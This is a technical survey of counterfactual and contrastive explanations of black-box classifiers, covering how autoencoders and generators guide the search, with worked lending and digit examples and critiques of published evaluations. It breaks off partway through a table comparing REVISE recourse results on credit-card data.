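# Autoencoder-based and counterfactual explanations of black-box models, and whether learned generators make them more trustworthy

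## What is a counterfactual explanation, and why involve a second model?

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input to a machine-learning model would have to change for the model to give a different output. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the explanation might be that the model would have approved it if the applicant's income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. If a classifier labels a photograph "serious", the explanation might be a nearly identical photograph, with the corners of the mouth raised, that the classifier labels "smiling".

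People want such explanations for black-box models, whose outputs they can observe but whose workings they cannot follow, either because the owner keeps the model closed or because it is too complex. Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem, in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, distinguish these from models simple enough to inspect, such as decision trees. A black box needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the model is finished. Some post-hoc methods train a simple stand-in to imitate the black box, and then explain the stand-in. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that a stand-in that agrees with the black box on 99 per cent of predictions can still mislead about the other 1 per cent. A counterfactual search can do without a stand-in because it tries changed inputs on the black box itself.

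Even so, many current methods add a second learned model to keep the changed input realistic. This model is usually an autoencoder or an image generator, and it is often as opaque as the model being explained. Researchers also use these models to find pertinent positives, the parts of an input that suffice for a decision, and pertinent negatives, the additions that would change it.

### Searching for the nearest change

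The usual starting point is a formula that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed for people on the receiving end of automated decisions. Such a person might want to understand the decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and the three argued that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. Their explanations have a fixed form: the model returned this score because certain variables had these values, and if the variables had had those other values, with everything else constant, it would have returned that score. The ideal explanation alters the values as little as possible. To find it, a computer looks for the changed input x′ that minimises

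λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f is the model and y′ is the output the person wants. The first term is the prediction loss, which shrinks to zero as the model's output for x′ approaches y′. The second is a distance that grows as x′ moves away from x. The number λ sets how much the prediction loss counts relative to the distance, and the procedure raises it step by step until the output is close enough to the target. The calculation is much like training a neural network, except that it changes the input data and keeps the model's weights fixed. Standard training software can therefore run the search, as long as it can compute how the output responds to small changes in the input. Wachter and colleagues also restart the search from several random points, since different starts can end in different counterfactuals.

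### A loan with several explanations

Take a toy lending model with two inputs, both in thousands of pounds:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.1 × debt − 1

The bank approves applicants who score zero or above. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the bank refuses. The score would reach zero with 10 more income, 5 less debt, or any of infinitely many combinations, such as 2 more income and 4 less debt. The model gives all of these the same score, so the choice among them depends on the distance measure.

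| Change | Straight-line (Euclidean) distance | Sum of changes (Manhattan distance) | Sum of changes, each divided by the feature's typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +10 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Debt −5 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Income +2, debt −4 | 4.5 | 6 | 0.9 |

The last column assumes a typical spread of 20 for income and 5 for debt. Each measure ranks a different counterfactual first. "Earn more", "owe less" and "do a little of both" are all true of the model, and which one the applicant hears depends on the measure somebody chose before the search began.

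*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) derives an exact formula for the Euclidean answer when the score is linear: the change equals the weights times the missing score, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here, 0.5 ÷ 0.0125 = 40, and multiplying the weights (0.05, −0.1) by 40 gives changes of +2 and −4. With squared Euclidean distance, a larger λ brings the search closer to the target score. At λ = 80 it stops halfway, with changes of +1 and −2 and a score of −0.25, and at λ = 720 it covers nine tenths of the gap.

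Wachter and colleagues preferred the measure in the last column. Its "typical spread" is the median absolute deviation, the median gap between people's values and the median value. Summing absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, so the result is easier to state. They showed why the choice of measure matters with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, with zero as the average prediction. One student had a prediction of 0.54, a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. A search using unweighted squared Euclidean distance, with race restricted to its two recorded values, reached zero by changing the grade average to −1.6, which no student can have. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so a huge change in them added little to the distance. The search using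 the weighted measure left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

For the two Black students in the same demonstration, the search raised the exam score and also changed race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual shows only some of the facts a decision depends on.

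### What goes wrong with images

The loan model takes two numbers as input, but an image classifier may take more than a hundred thousand, and on images the same search tends to return a picture that looks unchanged. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and finding one again means finding the smallest change to x that alters the output. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this, describing an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". In the loan example, the attack algorithm DeepFool would make the same change as the Euclidean counterfactual, adding 2 to income and subtracting 4 from debt.

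*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives one account of why the changes can be so small. Suppose a linear score has n inputs whose weights have average size m, and we shift every input by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score. The score then rises by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 input values. With an average weight of 0.001 and a shift of 0.007, which matched the smallest step an 8-bit image can record in the paper's demonstration, the score rises by about 1.05. Getting the same rise from one input of average weight would take a shift of about 1,050, far outside the range of any pixel. A search for the nearest image by Euclidean distance therefore spreads its change thinly over the whole picture.

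Deep networks are not linear, so the explanation may not apply to them as neatly as this arithmetic suggests. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along straight lines through the input space and found them unusually non-linear in the adversarial direction. There is stronger evidence that the changes can be small. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, for convolutional networks (the classic design for images) with random weights, a single step of gradient descent flips the output with probability at least 0.95. Relative to a typical input, the length of that step is on the order of one over the square root of the number of input values. For the image above, that is about a quarter of one per cent, times a constant that depends on the architecture. The proof assumes a fixed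 number of layers and smooth activation functions. It covers only untrained networks, but because these have seen no data, flawed training data cannot be the whole cause.

An adversarial example accurately shows a change that the model responds to, but a person comparing the two pictures learns nothing about which visible features mattered. Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactual explanations could avoid this problem because attackers use distances that favour small changes to many variables, and because the resulting images lie slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. Other researchers had fooled classifiers by altering a single pixel, and adversarial images can keep working after somebody prints and photographs them, which shows that they can exist in the real world. Browne and Swift argue that the difference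 lies in what the inputs mean to people, who reason about income but not about the brightness of one pixel among thousands.

Meaningful inputs do not rule out attacks, however. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines an applicant who gets a loan by declaring two more pets than she has. The number of pets is an intelligible input, but the change is still a trick. For Freiesleben, an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A flawless digit classifier would therefore have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it is a 9, but no adversarial examples. This test works well for digits but is harder to apply to loans because, as Browne and Swift observe, the prediction itself determines the outcome and there is no independent right answer to compare it with.

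Freiesleben also gives the reason that matters most for designing explanation methods. Realistic images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those from different classes lie far apart. The closest input on the other side of a decision boundary is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs.

This is why researchers began to require that counterfactuals be realistic. One way is to train the classifier itself to resist adversarial changes. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that such classifiers yield more coherent counterfactuals but are often significantly less accurate. Retraining also replaces the model that needed explaining, so the counterfactuals explain the new model instead of the original. The other way is to leave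 the classifier unchanged and add a second model of what realistic inputs look like.

### The second model

The second model has to capture the data manifold, the small part of the space of possible inputs where realistic examples lie. A handwritten digit on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like grey static. The digits people write differ in far fewer ways, such as slant, thickness and loop size, and smoothly changing one of these traces a path that stays among realistic digits.

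An autoencoder learns such a region from examples. Its encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called a code, and its decoder rebuilds the input from that code. Training adjusts both parts so that the rebuilt input matches the original. Because the code is too short to hold every pixel, the network has to learn regularities in its training data. An autoencoder trained on digits will rebuild a new digit well and static badly, so the rebuilding error roughly measures how far an input lies from the manifold.

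The latent space is the set of all possible codes. In an ordinary autoencoder, it can have gaps, where codes that no training example produced decode to nonsense. A variational autoencoder reduces this problem. For each input, its encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, and training penalises distributions that differ from a simple reference distribution, usually a bell curve centred on zero. Nearby codes then tend to decode to similar, fairly realistic inputs.

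Two other kinds of generator are common for images. A generative adversarial network trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, against a second network that learns to distinguish those images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in small steps, so it can start from noise and produce a new image. Oueslati and colleagues note that variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry images, adversarial networks are often unstable to train, and diffusion models have become the standard for image quality.

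In all these cases the generator narrows the search. A method can penalise changed inputs that are unrealistic according to the generator, or it can vary the code instead of the pixels and run the classifier on the decoded result. In *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues consider generators mainly useful for images, time series and other data whose individual numbers mean little to a person. Most methods for tables of named features don't use a generator.

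Using a generator is not enough to distinguish a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial attack. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method that searches the codes of a variational autoencoder, with an attack that searches the codes of a generative adversarial network. If both use the same generator and encoder, and the explanation method has no protected features to hold fixed, the two objectives are identical. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) stress in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that adversarial examples also exist on the data manifold. They therefore measure distance between images with the internal features of networks trained to resist attack, which adds another learned model. In the mathematics of these methods, "the data manifold" often means the set of outputs the generator can produce, which matches reality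 only as well as the generator does.

### Four qualities of an explanation

A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's output. Cutting the applicant's debt from 15 to 10 is valid because the score reaches zero. Cutting it to 11 with income unchanged leaves the score at −0.1, so it is not valid. Benchmarks such as *CEL* (2026) report validity for classifiers as the share of attempts that reach the target output.

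Minimality means that the change is small, which can be measured in more than one way. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes the number of features changed from the distance between the original and changed inputs. The smallest change can differ between the two measures. For example, raising income by 2 and cutting debt by 4 leads to approval with the shortest straight-line distance, but cutting debt by 5 also leads to approval and changes only one feature.

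Plausibility has two senses as well. It can mean agreement with real data, or it can mean that the result looks convincing to people. An applicant with an income of 15 and a debt of 5 scores −0.75. If the search minimizes the plain sum of changes, it will recommend a debt of −2.5, which is valid and minimal but implausible in both senses. A generated face can be plausible in only the second sense if it looks natural to a viewer but combines features that never occur together in the data. Agreement with data is usually measured with learned models too. *CEL* uses the likelihood that a trained density model assigns to the counterfactual, and *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained to clean up corrupted inputs. The generator and the model used to score its realism may therefore make the same mistakes.

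Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model has learned or does. Altmeyer and colleagues write that counterfactuals achieve full fidelity by construction, because the search runs against the black box itself. This guarantees the model's output for the changed input, but it doesn't show which of the changes produced that output. Suppose a counterfactual for a loan application lowers the debt by 5 and also switches the applicant's gender, although the model ignores gender. The counterfactual is valid, but the applicant will reasonably conclude that gender counted. Realism can conflict with faithfulness in images too. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that if a classifier wrongly relies on the background of a photograph, a poor-quality image that clearly exposes this flaw is worth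 more than a high-quality one that does not.

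## How does an autoencoder help find what is sufficient and what is absent?

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses a medical example to introduce a way of explaining classifiers. A patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills. A doctor will probably diagnose flu rather than pneumonia, and will give the missing symptoms as part of the reason. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives, because their presence supports the diagnosis. Sputum and chills are pertinent negatives, because the diagnosis depends on their absence.

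The three symptoms also fit pneumonia, so they are enough to diagnose flu only if the other two are absent. The same condition applies to the computer method, which tests a pertinent positive with every other feature set to zero.

The contrastive explanations method runs two searches on each input. One finds the pertinent positive, which is what is present and sufficient for the prediction, and the other finds the pertinent negative, which is what must be absent. In an image of a handwritten digit, the black background pixels have the value zero, so lit pixels count as present and black ones as absent. For one image of a 3, the pertinent positive was a set of lit pixels that itself looked like a 3. The pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have made the classifier label the image a 5.

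### Two searches with opposite rules

Let x be the original image. In the search for a pertinent negative, δ is what the search adds to x, and the computer minimises

c × max(s_orig(x + δ) − s_rival(x + δ), −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

In the search for a pertinent positive, δ is what remains of x after deletions. The classifier sees δ alone, and the computer minimises

c × max(s_rival(δ) − s_orig(δ), −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

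Here s_orig is the classifier's score for the class it assigned to the original image, s_rival is the highest score of any other class, and AE stands for the autoencoder's reconstruction. The weights c, β and γ set how much each part counts.

The first part is a hinge loss, which falls steadily until it reaches a floor and then stays flat. Suppose the classifier gives an image 5.0 for "3" and 3.2 for "5", with every other digit lower, and the margin κ is 0. The loss is 5.0 − 3.2 = 1.8. An added stroke changes the scores to 4.1 and 4.6. The difference is now −0.5, which is below the floor of 0, so the loss is 0. Raising the score for "5" further would not reduce this loss, and the other terms then shrink the stroke towards the smallest one that still puts "5" ahead. With a margin of 1, the floor would be −1 and the search would continue until "5" led by a full point. For a pertinent positive,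 the subtraction is reversed, and the loss reaches 0 once "3" scores highest on the remaining pixels alone.

The next two terms keep δ small, and together they are called an elastic net. The first, ‖δ‖₁, sums the absolute values of the entries, which keeps the number of nonzero pixels low. The second, ‖δ‖₂², sums their squares, which penalizes large entries more heavily. For example, one pixel of 0.5 and five pixels of 0.1 have the same absolute sum, but the squares add up to 0.25 for the single pixel and 0.05 for the five.

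The last term is the squared difference between an image and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The autoencoder receives the whole altered digit for a pertinent negative, but only the fragment for a pertinent positive. Dhurandhar and colleagues set γ to 100 with the autoencoder and to 0 without it.

The search for a pertinent positive can only delete, because a pertinent positive must consist of things that were in the image, and the search for a pertinent negative can only add, because a pertinent negative must consist of things that were missing. If the second search could also erase, it might change the class by removing a stroke, and the claim that the digit is a 3 "because these pixels are absent" would then be false. An ordinary adversarial attack adds and deletes at the same time. The restriction rules out some natural changes. For example, the easiest way to turn an 8 into a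 3 is to erase its left side, which an additions-only search cannot do.

Dhurandhar and colleagues minimised these formulas with FISTA, a fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. The search for a pertinent negative starts with no change and takes 1,000 steps. Each step moves δ in the direction that most reduces the smooth terms, with some momentum from the previous step. It then shrinks the size of every entry by β, setting entries smaller than β to zero, and moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge. With β = 0.1, the value they used, an entry of 0.35 shrinks to 0.25 and an entry of 0.07 becomes 0.

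The procedure searches separately for the weight c, over nine rounds. If the stroke in the example adds 0.4 to each of ten pixels, and the autoencoder term is left out, the loss with the stroke is 0.1 × 4 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.0. The loss for the unchanged image is 1.8c, which is only 0.18 at the starting value of c = 0.1. The procedure multiplies c by ten after every round in which the class never changes. At c = 10, the loss for the unchanged image is 18, so adding the stroke gives the lower loss.

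Among the steps that succeeded, the procedure returns the one with the smallest elastic-net penalty, which favors sparse solutions. The autoencoder's reconstruction error affects which candidates the search passes through, but not the final choice among them.

### Digits, invoices and brain scans

Dhurandhar and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of data but used the autoencoder only for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their classifier was a convolutional network with 99.4 per cent accuracy on test images. The autoencoder compressed each image from 784 pixels to 196 numbers. The researchers ran the searches with and without it and compared the pictures by eye, without collecting ratings from other people or measuring realism numerically.

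They judged that the autoencoder clearly improved many of the explanations. The line that turns a 4 into a 9 became more pronounced, and so did the change from a 7 to a 9. When a 0 became an 8, the autoencoder helped make the two loops similar in size. For one image of a 2, the pertinent positive was a small part of the tail without the autoencoder, but with it the tail was much thicker and more of the curve appeared.

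The pertinent positive found with the autoencoder generally contained all the pixels of the one found without it, plus others. Dhurandhar and colleagues report the same level of classifier confidence for both, so the extra pixels were unnecessary for the classification, although they made the fragment easier for a person to recognise. The extra pixels probably appear because an autoencoder trained on whole digits reconstructs nearly whole digits better than small fragments, which makes the penalty lower for larger fragments. The method defines a pertinent positive as a minimal set, so the version without the autoencoder is better by that definition.

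The second data set held millions of invoices from a large corporation, whose approval team had labelled them low, medium or high risk. A neural network predicted the labels with 91.6 per cent accuracy. Any permitted combination of features seemed reasonable, so the researchers saw no need for an autoencoder. Experts looked at 45 invoices, 15 from each risk level, and judged whether the highlighted features suited the classification. One medium-risk invoice had a registered vendor and a risky type of commodity as its pertinent positives. Its pertinent negative was the vendor's absence from a government list of forbidden parties. The expert agreed and added that the invoice would certainly have been blocked if the vendor had been on the list.

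For comparison, the experts also judged two methods that score the features present in an input. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around that input, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network to divide it among the features.

| Method | Experts agreed with what was present | Experts agreed with what was absent |
|---|---|---|
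| Contrastive explanations | 90.3% | 94.7% |
| LRP | 88.2% | – |
| LIME | 86.6% | – |

The last column is empty for LIME and LRP because neither method looks for missing features. They can mark a feature as counting against the prediction, but that feature is still present in the input. The differences in the other column are small. One invoice in 45 is 2.2 percentage points, so the lead over LRP is about one invoice and the lead over LIME is fewer than two. The experts were also judging plausibility, meaning whether the reasons made sense to them. A network could reach its answer through worse reasoning than the experts would use, and an explanation that hid this would have scored well.

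The third experiment used brain scans of 147 autistic and 146 other people. Each scan became a table of 200 by 200 correlations between brain regions, and there were too few scans to train a good autoencoder on tables that large. Dhurandhar and colleagues examined ten subjects, five labelled autistic by the classifier and five labelled typical. In four of the five labelled autistic, the pertinent positives most often involved the brain's visual network. LRP found the same pattern in only two. The pertinent negatives in all five mostly involved the default mode network, a group of regions in the cerebral cortex. In the subjects labelled typical, the pertinent positives mostly involved the default mode network and the pertinent negatives the visual network.

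Dhurandhar and colleagues treat this finding's agreement with earlier research on autism as evidence for the method. The evidence is weak because the classifier was right about only 61 per cent of subjects, when always guessing "autistic" would have been right about 50 per cent. A faithful explanation of such a poor classifier need not agree with neuroscience. "Most often" also describes a low frequency here, since the stated probability for the visual network was just above 0.26.

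### Why every explanation passed

Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested the approach numerically on all three data sets. They gave the classifier each pertinent positive by itself and each original input with its pertinent negative added. Every pertinent positive kept the original class, and every pertinent negative changed it. They concluded from these results that the approach "can be trusted" to produce informative explanations.

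This result follows mostly from how the procedure selects its answers. It considers only steps where the hinge loss is 0, which, with a margin of 0, means that the class has already stayed the same or changed as required (apart from an exact tie). Testing the answers on the same classifier repeats that check, so the test shows only whether the search finds an answer at all. For pertinent positives an answer always exists, because the complete image keeps its own class. For pertinent negatives success was not guaranteed, so the result does show that additions alone could always change the decision on the inputs tested.

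The test does not show whether the answer is minimal, which is the other half of the definition. Deep networks have complicated score surfaces, so a search by small steps can miss a smaller answer. Artelt, Hinder and colleagues note in *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (2021) that many methods find pertinent positives but cannot guarantee that they are the best possible.

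### Realistic, but as the wrong digit

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, found a weakness in the reconstruction penalty. They started with an image of a 5 and used the penalty to search for a counterfactual. The classifier labelled the resulting image 3, but it still looked like a 5 to a person, and the autoencoder reconstructed it as a clear 5. The penalty was low because the image resembled a digit, and it did not depend on which digit.

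The same can happen with houses. Suppose a model values a house below £500,000, and increasing the number of bedrooms in its data raises the valuation above that. The altered house may be fairly ordinary among houses in general, but its floor area is still typical of the cheaper ones. Van Looveren and Klaise therefore want a counterfactual to resemble real members of its new class.

Prototype-guided search uses the autoencoder's encoder to guide changes to the image. The classifier first labels a sample of training images. For each class, the method finds the images whose codes are nearest to the original's and averages those codes into a prototype. It then picks the nearest prototype from a different class and adds a penalty to the objective that grows with the distance between the changed image's code and that prototype. The search still changes pixels directly, unlike methods that move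 through the latent space. It can both add to the image and delete from it, so its results are counterfactuals in the general sense rather than strict pertinent negatives.

Van Looveren and Klaise compared six versions of the objective on MNIST, with 1,500 counterfactuals for each. To measure realism, they trained a separate autoencoder on each digit class, then reconstructed each counterfactual with the autoencoders for its new and original classes. They divided the new class's reconstruction error by the original class's. A ratio below 1 means the counterfactual is closer to its new class than to its original one.

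| Terms used besides sparsity | Average time (seconds) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 13.1 | 1.56 |
| Prediction loss, reconstruction penalty | 8.4 | 1.36 |
| Prediction loss, prototype | 3.1 | 1.16 |
| Prediction loss, reconstruction penalty, prototype | 2.3 | 1.21 |
| Prototype | 1.9 | 1.10 |
| Reconstruction penalty, prototype | 4.0 | 1.19 |

The reconstruction penalty helped when it was the only guide to realism, which gives some numerical support to the visual impression from 2018. When the search already used the prototype, adding the penalty made the ratio slightly worse. The encoder's representation of where each class lies was more useful than the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct an image. The simplest search produced the sparsest changes, so the more realistic results were less minimal.

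However, all six averages are above 1. Even with the best version, the autoencoder for the original digit still rebuilt the counterfactuals slightly better on average. The scoring autoencoders may also make the same mistakes as the autoencoder that guided the search.

Prototypes do not require a learned model. For a table of measurements from breast-tumour cells, Van Looveren and Klaise used a nearby real example from the other class as the prototype. This reduced the error ratio from 2.07 to 0.94 and the search time to 13 per cent of what it had been. They used the class-specific autoencoders only to score the results.

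### Additions to a colour photograph

An addition is easy to define on a black background, where it means brightening pixels. In a colour photograph, no pixel value means "empty", and brightening a dark object against a bright wall makes the object vanish. *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019) instead defines additions as new attributes, such as a fringe or heavy make-up. The paper explains a classifier that sorts photographs of celebrities by age, sex and whether the person is smiling.

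This takes several more learned models. A generative adversarial network produces realistic faces, and eleven small classifiers score attributes such as hair colour, lipstick and high cheekbones. The search for a pertinent negative penalises any fall in an attribute's score and any unnecessary rise, while the hinge loss pushes the face into another class. In one example, adding brown hair, make-up and a fringe turned a young, smiling man into an old, smiling woman. The search can still remove attributes, because removal is only penalised. In another example, it turned a woman into a man partly by removing her fringe.

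The words in the explanation come from attribute classifiers, some of which are inaccurate. On 1,000 test images, their accuracy ranged from 93.5 per cent for grey hair to 63.7 per cent for an oval face. "Oval face" nevertheless appears in the pertinent negatives of two of the five faces that Luss and colleagues discuss. A reader who is told that a face would count as old if it were more oval is relying on a classifier that was wrong on more than a third of the test images.

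Luss and colleagues build their pertinent positives from patches of the original photograph, without using the generator. The procedure ranks the patches and adds them one at a time until the classifier returns the original class. They report 100 per cent accuracy for these sets on the faces, against 30 per cent for both LIME and Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions with most influence on a class score. The stopping rule guarantees the 100 per cent, and the other two methods have no such rule, so size is the more informative comparison. On average, the pertinent positives used 16 of about 200 patches, compared with 75 for LIME and 17.6 for Grad-CAM.

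Luss and colleagues also asked 200 people in information-technology jobs to rate how useful they found each explanation. Participants rated the contrastive explanations slightly higher. The advantage came from the pertinent negatives, which participants could read as text, while the pertinent positives were rated about the same as Grad-CAM. The study did not test whether participants could predict the classifier's behaviour after seeing the explanations.

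### Exact answers for simpler models

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, criticise the original method because it has no theoretical guarantees and requires setting several weights, to which the results may be sensitive. They avoid these problems by giving up generality. Without the additions-only rule, a pertinent negative is the counterfactual with the smallest sum of absolute changes, which existing methods can compute efficiently for many standard models.

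For pertinent positives from a linear model, they give an exact procedure that only requires sorting. It ranks the features by how much each contributes to the decision, then keeps features from the top until the decision holds. The toy lending model from the previous section computes a score of 0.05 × income − 0.1 × debt − 1 and approves applicants who score zero or above. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10 scores 1, with income contributing 3 and debt contributing −1. Keeping only the income and the model's constant of −1 gives 3 − 1 = 2, so the income alone is enough for approval and is the pertinent positive.

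The applicant whom the bank refused has an income of 40 and a debt of 15. Setting both features to zero gives a score of −1, which is still a refusal. The smallest sufficient set is therefore empty, meaning that none of the applicant's features were needed for the refusal. Artelt and Hammer recognise this problem and suggest giving only the pertinent negative in such cases, or requiring that some features be kept.

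Another remedy is to choose a different value for "absent". Dhurandhar, Pedapati and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, observe that the original method treated zero as the least interesting value of every feature. Their version handles other kinds of data and needs only the class probabilities, so it also works on models such as random forests. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 8, and an absent feature takes the average value. The average applicant scores 0.2 and gets the loan. Restoring the refused applicant's debt of 15 lowers the score to −0.5, so the debt becomes the pertinent positive, even though the lending model and the applicant are the same as before.

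For models where sorting is not enough, Artelt and Hammer use two phases. The first finds a sparse input that keeps the predicted class, but it also shrinks the values of the remaining features. The second holds the removed features near zero and moves the others back towards their original values. On four small data sets with 4 to 30 features, a logistic regression needed only one feature each time to keep its prediction, which matched the sparsity of the exact procedure.

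They also report that the pertinent positives and negatives shared few features, and take this as a sign that the two complement each other. But this doesn't fit their results for two of the three kinds of model, logistic regression and a quadratic classifier. For these, the average number of shared features equals the average number in the pertinent positive, so the pertinent negative changed every feature in the pertinent positive. The pertinent negative therefore often told the user little more about which features mattered.

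On images of digits, the sparsest pertinent positives often contained only a few pixels or none, and Artelt and Hammer call them implausible. They restored plausibility without an autoencoder by requiring the result to lie where a Gaussian mixture fitted to the training data has high density, but gave up closeness to the original image. As with the autoencoder in 2018, the result looked more like a digit but was less like a minimal part of the input.

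### Enough, with what in place of the rest?

Recent research on pertinent positives in images mostly uses other names for them, such as minimal sufficient pixel sets. Much of it concerns the baseline, which is what replaces the removed pixels. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) sets them to zero after the usual preprocessing, so they are not always black. Its sets are only approximately minimal because exact computation is intractable, and the classifier sometimes has very low confidence in them. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) instead blurs everything outside the kept regions, and requires those regions to keep at least 90 per cent of the original score. The margin κ in the 2018 method could serve a similar purpose, but with a margin of 0 the original class only has to score slightly higher than any other.

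Filling the removed area with a constant value also produces images unlike any in the training data, and the outline of that area can itself reveal the class. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) includes tests that keep only 10 or 20 per cent of the pixels and estimate the others from their surroundings, with some noise added. Like the autoencoder penalty, this is meant to keep the classifier's inputs close to its training data, but it needs no trained generator and leaves the chosen pixels unchanged.

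A stricter definition of sufficiency avoids the choice of baseline by requiring the kept features to guarantee the model's decision whatever values the others take. Such guarantees are hard to compute. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) identifies monotonicity as the most important assumption behind the methods that can compute them. A model is monotonic if raising a feature's value never moves the decision down a fixed ranking of classes. Image classifiers rarely behave this way, because brightening a pixel may make a class more likely in one picture and less likely in another.

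A set of image regions can be sufficient without being necessary. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* collects several minimal sufficient sets for a single image, and if two of these sets share no region, neither is necessary. Dhurandhar and colleagues described their pertinent positives as both necessary and sufficient, whereas *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) distinguishes the two properties and reserves the term "complete explanation" for a set of pixels that has both.

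*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for sufficient sets of named concepts instead of pixels, and again finds that one image can have several. For some correctly classified pictures of ships, the concept "harbour" was sufficient by itself, and for some pictures of deer, "forest" was. Neither concept is part of the ship or the deer, so a reader can easily see that the classifier may be relying on the background.

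## How do methods search for counterfactuals inside a latent space?

The reconstruction penalty in the contrastive explanations method discourages unrealistic inputs, but the search can still return one if the other terms outweigh the penalty. Latent-space methods vary the code instead of the input and run the classifier on the decoded result, so every candidate is a decoder output. The decoder can still produce unrealistic inputs.

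The toy lending model, 0.05 × income − 0.1 × debt − 1, shows how this affects the answer. The refused applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 15, and scores −0.5. Suppose people with higher incomes in the bank's records also owe more, and a simple decoder has learned this pattern. It turns a single number, the code z, into an income of 20z and a debt of 5z + 5. The applicant's code is 2. Raising it to 3 adds 20 to income and 5 to debt, which raises the score by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, exactly the amount the applicant needed.

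The counterfactual is therefore an income of 60 and a debt of 20. A search over the features would find a much smaller change, raising income by 2 and lowering debt by 4, but no code decodes to an income of 42 and a debt of 11. The latent search returns a higher debt, even though debt lowers the score, because richer people in the records owe more.

### Following the gradient through the decoder

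Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, designed a method called REVISE to find recourse, meaning steps that could turn a refusal into an approval. They begin with an ideal. Among all inputs that are likely enough in the real population, find the one closest to the applicant that the classifier approves. Nobody knows how likely each input really is, so they train a generative model, usually a variational autoencoder, on the classifier's own training data. They then look for the code z that minimises

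loss(f(G(z)), approval) + λ × c(x, G(z))

Here f is the classifier, G is the decoder and c is the distance between the original input x and the decoded one, measured in the original features. In this formula λ multiplies the distance, so a larger λ should keep the result closer to the applicant. The search runs as follows:

1. The encoder turns the applicant's record into a starting code.
2. The decoder turns the code into a record, and the classifier labels it.
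3. If the label is still a refusal, the computer calculates how the formula responds to each number in the code. It does this by passing the gradient back through the classifier and then through the decoder. It moves the code a small step in the direction that lowers the total.
4. The computer repeats steps 2 and 3 until the classifier approves. The recourse is the list of features that differ between the original record and the final decoded one.

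Joshi and colleagues tried this on records of credit-card clients, with classifiers that predicted who would default the next month. For comparison, they used an earlier method that searches the features directly but works only for linear classifiers. For one client whom the classifiers expected to default, the methods proposed these changes, among others:

| Feature | Client's record | REVISE, linear classifier | REVISE, neural network | Direct search, linear classifier |
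|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest bill in six months | 2,240 | 3,461 | 1,549 | unchanged |
| Latest bill | 2,050 | 1,768 | 2,060 | unchanged |
| Latest payment | 80 | 28 | 0 | 6,010 |
| Months overdue | 12 | 1.05 | 0.4 | unchanged |

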